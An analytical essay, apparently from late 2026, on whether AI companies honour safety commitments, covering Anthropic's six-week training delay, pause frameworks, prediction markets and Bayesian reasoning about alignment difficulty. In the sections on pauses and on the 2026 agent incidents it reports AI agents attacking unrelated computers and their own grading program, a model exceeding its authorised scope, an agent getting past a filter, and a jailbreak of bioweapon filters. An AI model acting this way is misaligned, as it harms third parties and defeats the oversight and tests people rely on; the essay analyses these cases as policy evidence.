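Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last of them ranked first on one index of coding ability. GPT-6.2 Astra was out as well, so Anthropic was postponing its next generation while two competitors shipped theirs. Critics had expected a company in this situation to press on. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argued in September that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial ones rarely do, citing Boeing, which hid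 the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. By that standard, Anthropic's six weeks of postponement is more than a pessimist had reason to expect.

There is also decent evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic disclosed it in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, five weeks before the essay and before its shares went on sale. The company told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft, and that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors and cost it revenue. A company can face legal action for a false statement in a prospectus. For this reason, *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is otherwise scornful of the announcement, accepts that Anthropic moved something in its schedule.

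The rise in Anthropic's share price is weak evidence that investors expected the six-week delay to cost the company little. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. But index funds had to buy the stock that day because a large index provider was adding it, so nobody can separate the effect of their purchases from the reaction to the news.

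### What set the pauses off, and who decides when they end

Most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI paused in August after the Hugging Face break-in and again in September after the agent got round the filter, and Anthropic paused in the summer after its own break-ins. The exceptions are Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra, which the companies held back because of their own test results. Amodei says that neither an incident nor any credible concern about one prompted the November delay, but it came after four months of incidents at several companies and a midterm election in which, Johnson writes, voters showed a broad backlash against AI.

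A pause made under pressure still counts, because the pessimists' claim was about whether companies would stop, whatever the reason. A company that stops after an accident is behaving better than one that carries on. But stopping is easier after an accident, because customers, regulators and staff all expect it. So the November delay is better evidence than the August ones that a company would slow down at its own cost, as long as Amodei's account of the motive is accurate.

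The safety frameworks had little to do with these decisions. OpenAI's restriction on Astra in August came closest to an if-then commitment at work, because OpenAI imposed it when it could not rule out that the model had reached a level named in its framework. Anthropic's costliest decision, to withhold Mythos, concerned hacking, which was not among the four dangers covered by version 3.0 of its policy. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI research, the policy required almost nothing, and the company had already decided on the delay. Although the companies did stop, 2026 gave little support to the hope that written thresholds would determine when they did so.

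Amodei now wants Congress to impose restraints that the frameworks did not. One of his proposals would stop companies from training or deploying models above set capability levels until their safety and security had improved to match. This is very close to the promise Anthropic removed from its policy in February. He also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successor, compared with the 14 days Anthropic is trying on its own.

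Anthropic would wait 14 days per model generation on its own, while the proposed law would require 60 to 90, and the gap is a fair measure of how far the company will go alone. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. In September he had compared the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought 85 would have been more accurate. He assumed, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous stage. Over those six generations, Anthropic's rule would add 84 days and the proposed law between 360 and 540. Neither is enough if Häggström is right about the danger, and even if Amodei is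 right, only the law comes near Amodei's own estimate of what is needed.

Anthropic also decides for itself when the standard has been met. Outsiders did not see the original November date and will not see the run begin. Anthropic decides what counts as capability research, which the 14-day rule covers, and what counts as safety research, which the rule exempts. One critic on X suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule by six weeks and presented the slip as restraint. In the prospectus, Anthropic described the delay as a choice, which is some evidence against this, but a company that expected to be late could have made the same choice more easily.

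Outsiders may soon be able to check whether Anthropic was ready to start in November. Johnson reports that Anthropic has embedded staff from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, with "employee-like access" to its models, and Amodei says the work has begun. Anthropic has therefore kept at least part of its September pledge on embedded evaluators, which was previously untested. METR also studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, the period in which the company filed its prospectus. If METR's staff saw the training schedule, they could tell whether Anthropic was ready.

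### Mowshowitz's undertaking

In April 2026, weeks after Anthropic dropped its general pause commitment, Mowshowitz promised to admit he had been wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at important cost. Few critics have said in advance what would change their minds. However, he did not define "extended" or "important", and whether the November announcement meets his condition depends on those definitions.

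The cost is probably important, since nearly half of a three-month lead is a lot to give up voluntarily, even if smaller-scale research recovers some of it. The six-week period is harder to call extended. It is short for a project that takes many months, and shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to impose on every new model. The Mythos hold lasted long enough, and he describes it as costly, but it kept a product off the market while Anthropic could keep building models. The test is not yet met on the ordinary meaning of the words, though someone who measures "extended" against the size of the lead could reasonably say that it is.

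Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In a reply dated 2 December, Mowshowitz said he could find no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or why he thinks Anthropic would notice if that were false and then stop. He also called the standard of safety at the top of Amodei's "Race to the Top" woefully inadequate. Amodei's promise has the form of an if-then commitment, but the condition is a belief held by the company's leaders, so outsiders can't tell when it has been met.

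Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, or would think even that a mistake. If Amodei would support such a pause, then competition limits Anthropic's November delay to six weeks, but if he would not, Anthropic might not stop for long even without rivals.

### What would settle it

January 2027 is the next useful date for judging whether Anthropic would slow down to its own disadvantage. Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". An extension would be harder for Anthropic than the original delay, because rivals would have had longer to pull ahead and the company would have to tell its new shareholders about it.

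Extending a delay would be much stronger evidence than announcing a brief one, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that Anthropic would stop for a long time if safety required it, and an 80% chance that it would only ever delay briefly. A company of the first kind might be 60% likely to announce a six-week delay in these circumstances, and one of the second kind 40% likely. The announcement is then 1.5 times as likely from the first kind, so the reader's 20% should rise to about 27%. Suppose instead that Anthropic holds out for six months while a rival takes a clear lead, and that the first kind would do this 30% of the time and the second kind 3%. That is ten times as likely from the first kind, so the 20% should rise to about 71%. The exact figures don't matter much, because both kinds of company would delay briefly, which makes a brief delay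 weak evidence of which kind Anthropic is.

If Anthropic starts on time in January, outsiders will need to know what improved. Mathur reported that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, which suggests real work, but that count doesn't show how many flaws remain. In the summer Anthropic gave its reassigned teams criteria for returning to their old jobs. It could publish similar criteria for the training run and let the embedded evaluators say whether it had met them. Otherwise the delay will look like what one trader on the 2023 Manifold market predicted, a stop of a month or two followed by a token improvement. Yudkowsky's advice not to count a promise until a company has honoured it still applies.

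The release pause is a cleaner test because outsiders can see whether it holds. If Anthropic publicly launches a new frontier model in the next few months, it should be able to show how its misuse classifiers have changed since November. If a rival launches something much better first and Anthropic still waits, it will be losing customers to keep to a standard it set itself.

OpenAI could supply the missing evidence about its past conduct by publishing the dates on which the September pause began and ended, the training runs it covered, and the safeguards that made the company confident enough to resume. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other companies to make the same commitment. They gave no capability threshold and no way to enforce the commitment, so the dates of the September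 pause would be better evidence of what OpenAI does under pressure.

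## What the record says about institutions and what it says about alignment

Some people who expected AI companies to weaken their promises also expect AI to become uncontrollable. Yudkowsky is the best-known example. In 2026 he asked readers to notice how often his cynicism turns out to be right, and he didn't limit the request to company policies. If he was right about Anthropic's pause commitment, readers may naturally wonder whether he is right about alignment too.

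A pessimist who predicted that companies would break their safety promises may also be right that alignment is hard, but the broken promises are poor evidence for it. A company in a close race is about as likely to weaken a burdensome promise if alignment is easy as if it is hard. A correct forecast about companies does justify a little more trust in the forecaster on other subjects. Unreliable companies also make a bad outcome more likely, however hard the technical problem is.

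### Why broken promises say little about difficulty

Evidence should raise confidence in a belief only to the extent that it is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that alignment is hard, meaning that it needs many more years of work than companies are planning for. She also thinks a company in a close race has an 85% chance of weakening its pause commitment within three years if alignment is hard, and an 80% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.80, or about 1.06. When Anthropic drops its commitment, her estimate should rise from 40% to about 41.5%.

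Even the direction of the change is uncertain. If alignment is hard, safeguards cost more, which gives a company more reason to abandon its promise. But the difficulty may also produce frightening test results, which would give the company's leaders a reason to keep it. If the reader thought the chance of a broken promise was 70% if alignment is hard and 80% if it is not, news that the company broke its promise should lower her 40% to about 37%.

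The reasons Anthropic gave for the change suggest that it was about as likely whether alignment is easy or hard. Williams and Freund name two, competition from less responsible rivals and the incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, and both would apply if alignment were easy. Karnofsky gave a third reason that is partly technical. He discussed whether Anthropic could sprint to make arbitrarily powerful AI low-risk, and one obstacle he raised was that superintelligent systems might seek power against their developers' wishes. He concluded that nobody could be confident enough of success to justify a unilateral commitment. That is some evidence that alignment isn't trivially easy, but a sensible person could have been that unsure in 2026 even if the problem later proved manageable.

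Kept promises are equally weak evidence about technical difficulty. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 promise to make its models harder to jailbreak, yet a group of testers later found a general way past the filters for biological weapons, which one of them estimated took around 40 person-hours. The testers reported the flaw and Anthropic fixed it. Blocking jailbreaks is a different problem from alignment, but the case shows that a company can keep its promise and still have a safeguard that a few people can defeat in a week.

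### What a good record is worth

A correct forecast can still matter indirectly, by making the forecaster more credible. Suppose a critic says alignment is hard, and our reader thinks the critic is equally likely to be a good judge of AI questions or to have no judgement about them. A good judge would call alignment hard 70% of the time if it is hard and 30% of the time if it is easy. Someone with no judgement would call it hard half the time in either case. The critic is therefore 1.5 times as likely to call alignment hard if it is hard (60%) as if it is easy (40%), so hearing this opinion raises the reader's probability that alignment is hard from 40% to 50%.

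Then the critic's forecast that Anthropic would drop its pause commitment comes true. If a good judge had a 90% chance of getting this right and a poor one had 60%, the reader should now think it 60% likely that the critic is a good judge. The critic's opinion on alignment is now about 1.63 times as likely if alignment is hard as if it isn't (0.62/0.38), which moves the reader's estimate that alignment is hard from 50% to 52%.

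The estimate would rise further, to about 57%, if a poor judge had only a 20% chance of getting the forecast right. But this forecast wasn't that hard, since even Karnofsky had expected much the same of voluntary promises in the long run.

The calculation also assumes that someone who judges companies well judges alignment equally well, and there is some reason to doubt it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 contest on long-term risks, including AI. The 169 participants were either subject experts or superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had been settled, and the two groups had done about equally well. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that accuracy on these questions had no correlation with beliefs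 about existential risk, so a reader couldn't use the scores to decide whose beliefs to trust.

The contest was an imperfect test. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly, so simple rules did well. Skill at such questions may have little to do with foreseeing what a new technology will do. There is more direct evidence that forecasting skill doesn't always carry over to AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment, run from 2021 to 2023 by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. It recommends scoring forecasters on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, but treats the use of those scores for long-range questions as an unsolved problem.

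Forecasts about how AI models behave are a better guide to a person's judgement of alignment than forecasts about what would happen to Anthropic's policy, and the pessimists have done less well on them. One participant in an online discussion argued that some predictions from 2022 had held up poorly, in particular that models would learn to reason in a code people couldn't read. The same person noted that some models act as if they care about human values in a surprisingly wide range of situations. Another participant thought this justified only a small change of view, because it showed that current training methods work at current levels of ability, which is not what the pessimists' main forecast is about. Both participants have a point.

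Habryka saw Anthropic's confidence that it could hold off state-backed hackers as a serious mark against its ability to judge whether it can solve hard safety problems. Computer security is an old field with a long record of failures, so it should be much easier to judge whether a company's defenses will hold than whether a model has hidden aims. If Anthropic was overconfident about security, it may well be overconfident about alignment.

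This is a good reason to discount Anthropic's assurances. It doesn't make alignment any harder, so people who concluded from the research that alignment is manageable have no reason to change their minds, but those who thought so mainly because Amodei believes AI can be built safely should now be less sure.

### How unreliable companies raise the risk

The best reply is that broken promises can be dangerous even if alignment isn't hard. Many plans for making AI safe depend on testing each new model and fixing its faults before going further. Such a plan fails if the company goes ahead after a bad test result, even when the fault was fixable.

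The next calculation, also with invented numbers, shows how much this can matter. If alignment is easy, a powerful new model has a 10% chance of a catastrophic fault, and tests catch 80% of such faults. If it is hard, the chance is 60% and tests catch half. A catastrophe follows if the tests miss the fault or if the company continues after they catch it.

| | Company stops after 90% of bad results | Company stops after 30% of bad results |
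|---|---|---|
| Risk if alignment is easy | 2.8% | 7.6% |
| Risk if alignment is hard | 33% | 51% |
| Overall risk, with a 40% chance that it is hard | 15% | 25% |

The overall risk rises by ten percentage points, although the reader's estimate of the technical difficulty stays at 40%. So it is reasonable to worry more about the outcome because companies weakened their promises, but not about the difficulty of the problem. The increase applies only to people whose opinion of the companies has changed. Someone who already expected in 2023 that companies would stop only 30% of the time should still put the risk at 25%.

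The table also shows that unreliable companies increase the risk most, in relative terms, when alignment is easy. They nearly triple it in that case, but raise it by only about half when alignment is hard. If tests caught nothing, breaking a promise to stop after a bad result would not add to the risk. People who think that no available test can detect a dangerous model therefore have the least reason to regret the loss of the pause commitment. Most of them wanted companies to stop without waiting for a test result.

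This helps to explain a disagreement from 2023 over Christiano's claim that very good policies could cut the risk tenfold. In this simple model, a tenfold cut requires tests that catch 90% of dangerous faults and companies that always stop when a test finds one. In a comment on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano suggested a standard that flags more than 90% of unsafe cases. But if companies stop only 30% of the time, tests that catch 90% of faults prevent 27% of catastrophes, which reduces the risk by a factor of about 1.4.

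The commenter who had called the tenfold claim "wild" on technical grounds put the factor at about 1.25. His first estimate was nearer 1.15, but he raised it after another reader argued that national and international policies can have very large effects. So a technical pessimist can arrive at roughly the same number as a technical optimist who distrusts the companies. Christiano was closer to that kind of optimist than his headline figure suggests, because he assumed international coordination and worried mainly that developers wouldn't adopt good policies or carry them out properly.

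The two men disagreed mainly about whether more effort would solve the problem. Christiano thought that a $10 trillion industry, halted for years over safety, might put a thousand times as much effort into alignment as a careless one would. He also saw a significant chance, perhaps 50%, that the world could hold off for many years if the problem remained unsolved. The commenter first guessed that a thousandfold increase in effort would remove only about 5% of the risk, then raised his guess to about 20%. If Christiano was right, companies that break their promises to stop can keep a solvable problem from being solved in time, which is the outcome technical pessimists have always predicted.

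### The Superalignment markets

Prediction markets can also mix the two kinds of pessimism. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* before 2027 looked like a question about science. Its creator wanted a breakthrough about as important to alignment as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was to deep learning. One example was finding the part of GPT-3 that does addition, then editing the model so that it makes a particular mistake, such as carrying a digit two places instead of one. Another was detecting a language model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and working out when in training the pretense develops.

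The market resolved NO on 17 May 2024, more than two and a half years before its deadline, because OpenAI had just dissolved the team. Under the rules, the market would resolve NO if the team dissolved or significantly reorganised first. No one had shown that the research couldn't work.

The result is therefore evidence about OpenAI as an institution. Traders who bet NO because they thought alignment was too hard won play money for a reason unrelated to their argument. The market would have resolved the same way if a former member of the team had made the breakthrough at Anthropic a year later.

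Even before the team closed, you couldn't tell from the market price whether traders were pessimistic about the technical problem or about the institution. A mainly technical pessimist might have given the team a 40% chance of surviving to the deadline and a 10% chance of a breakthrough if it did. A mainly institutional pessimist might have given it a 10% chance of surviving and a 40% chance of a breakthrough if it did. Both would have put the chance of YES at 4%, ignoring any breakthrough made before the team closed.

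A second market had the same problem. Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* would resolve YES if Yudkowsky judged that OpenAI had solved the core technical challenges by July 2027. It would also resolve NO if the team dissolved. One trader couldn't think of an uncertain market that deserved a lower price. The market closed on 20 May 2024, after its creator decided that a post Yudkowsky had shared was sufficient evidence of his view. A commenter had already pointed out that people might disagree about whether a problem was technical or political. The creator settled this by using Yudkowsky's definition of the core challenges, but a management decision to dissolve the team could still determine the outcome.

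A better question would have cancelled all bets if the team closed early, so that the price reflected only the chance of success if the work continued. A separate market could have covered whether the team would survive. Citing the NO as evidence that alignment is hard treats OpenAI's decision to close the team as if it were a failed experiment.

### The agent incidents of 2026

The break-ins of summer 2026 are harder to classify because several things went wrong at once. In an alignment failure, an AI system pursues something its developers didn't want. In a containment failure, the barriers around the system don't hold. In a failure of care, people neglect precautions they already know how to take. One way to tell these failures apart is to ask whether the incident would still have happened without one of them.

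OpenAI had told its agents to hack, so the break-in at Hugging Face doesn't by itself show that they had unwanted aims. Their attacks on unrelated computers and on the program grading them are stronger evidence, because better-aligned agents would have left both alone even with a way out. Containment failed too, since sound barriers would have kept the same agents from harming anyone outside OpenAI. Whether OpenAI was careless depends on how thoroughly it had checked the isolation it relied on, and outsiders would need its test records to judge that.

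The break-ins by Anthropic's own models look more like carelessness by the company, because it had switched off the usual cyber safeguards before asking the models to hack. A model that attacks the wrong target during such a test may have misunderstood which systems the test covered. This is still a safety problem, but better instructions and tighter network limits would probably solve much of it.

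The clearest evidence about alignment comes from a case in which OpenAI caught the problem. It shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. The Superalignment case is less clear evidence because the institution failed before anyone could find out whether the research worked.

Such incidents can be stronger evidence about alignment than all the broken promises, though they don't show that the problem is unsolvable. Suppose that models trained with current methods would exceed their authority in tests 90% of the time if alignment is hard and 60% of the time if it is easy. Seeing this would raise a reader's probability that alignment is hard from 40% to 50%, compared with 41.5% after the broken promise. If a badly configured test explains the behaviour, the ratio of the two rates falls back towards 1, so the incident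 is weaker evidence. A company's account of an incident therefore needs enough detail for outsiders to tell whether the cause was a failure of alignment, containment or care.

### The lessons the participants drew

After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, people who had argued about safety frameworks since 2023 reached very different conclusions, many of them in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. These were mostly about strategy, and the record supports some better than others.

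Hubinger put less weight on the route he had proposed in 2023 because he no longer expected governments to turn the policies into law. His reasoning is sound, but his expectation about governments is less certain. California already required companies to publish frameworks, and by November Amodei was asking Congress for something close to the old pause commitment. Hubinger also described version 3.0 as a move to a theory based on transparency. If openness about risks leads voters or legislators to demand rules, as METR's review seems to have done on a small scale, transparency may still lead governments to turn the policies into law.

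Habryka went much further. He argued that the strategy of building tests and tying promises to them had failed, and that it had taken up around 60% of the field's talent and funding. "There are no ifs, there are also no thens," he wrote. He wanted the field to work instead on persuading policymakers of the danger directly, and on measures that slow AI now, such as legal liability for harm, limits on data centres and taxes on chips.

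Habryka is right that Anthropic abandoned the most demanding "then". But his slogan leaves out ASL-3, where Anthropic did add the safeguards. It also implies that testing is useful only if a company has promised to act on the results. One METR employee described the group's purpose as keeping the world from being surprised by an AI catastrophe, which doesn't require any such promise. Habryka's estimates of how much effort went into the strategy are also rough. He first said that most of Anthropic's safety work had revolved around its policy, then lowered his estimate to 15% to 20% after Karnofsky objected.

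Karnofsky thought the record counted even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause. Political will to slow AI had been far weaker than he had hoped, and he saw roughly no momentum for rules meant to slow it immediately, while California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers both borrowed from safety frameworks. If laws are the measure, his argument is stronger. But if Habryka is even roughly right about where the money and people went, the strategy based on safety frameworks had several times the resources and should have produced several times the results. It is also unclear how many testing laws would be worth as much as one that slowed AI developers down, which neither strategy had achieved by February 2026.

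Karnofsky also argued that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point Anthropic's first policy implied, because it would have kept researchers from studying more capable models and prevented almost no catastrophic risk. Habryka partly agreed. He said that he would probably have chosen to halt at about the level of ability he expected AI to reach in early 2027, and that he had never thought a sudden pause in 2023 was feasible. He wanted to start slowing down early because governments would need years to coordinate. So their disagreement about timing is mainly about institutions. Waiting for the right moment to stop is a poor plan if nobody will be able to stop then, and Anthropic's rewrite of its policy made it more likely that nobody will.

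Mowshowitz concluded that people who had said the commitments wouldn't hold deserved credit, or "Bayes points", and that those who had trusted them should lose some. He is right about company promises, but the amount of credit depends on how much better a forecaster did than everyone else. The Manifold market opened at about a 35% chance of a pause, or 65% for no pause. A critic who had said 90% for no pause would have put 1.4 times as much probability on what seems to have happened. A reader who had trusted the critic and the market equally should now favour the critic by about 58% to 42%. That gain is much too small to settle whether AI will kill everyone.

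Another of Mowshowitz's lessons has held up better. In April 2026 he wrote that he had much more hope that a company would take a stand now than that it would keep a promise to take one later, and he gave Anthropic credit for standing its ground in a confrontation with the US Department of War. The pauses later that year mostly fit this, since the written thresholds played little part in them. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's six-week delay deserves more weight than Amodei's assurance that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely.
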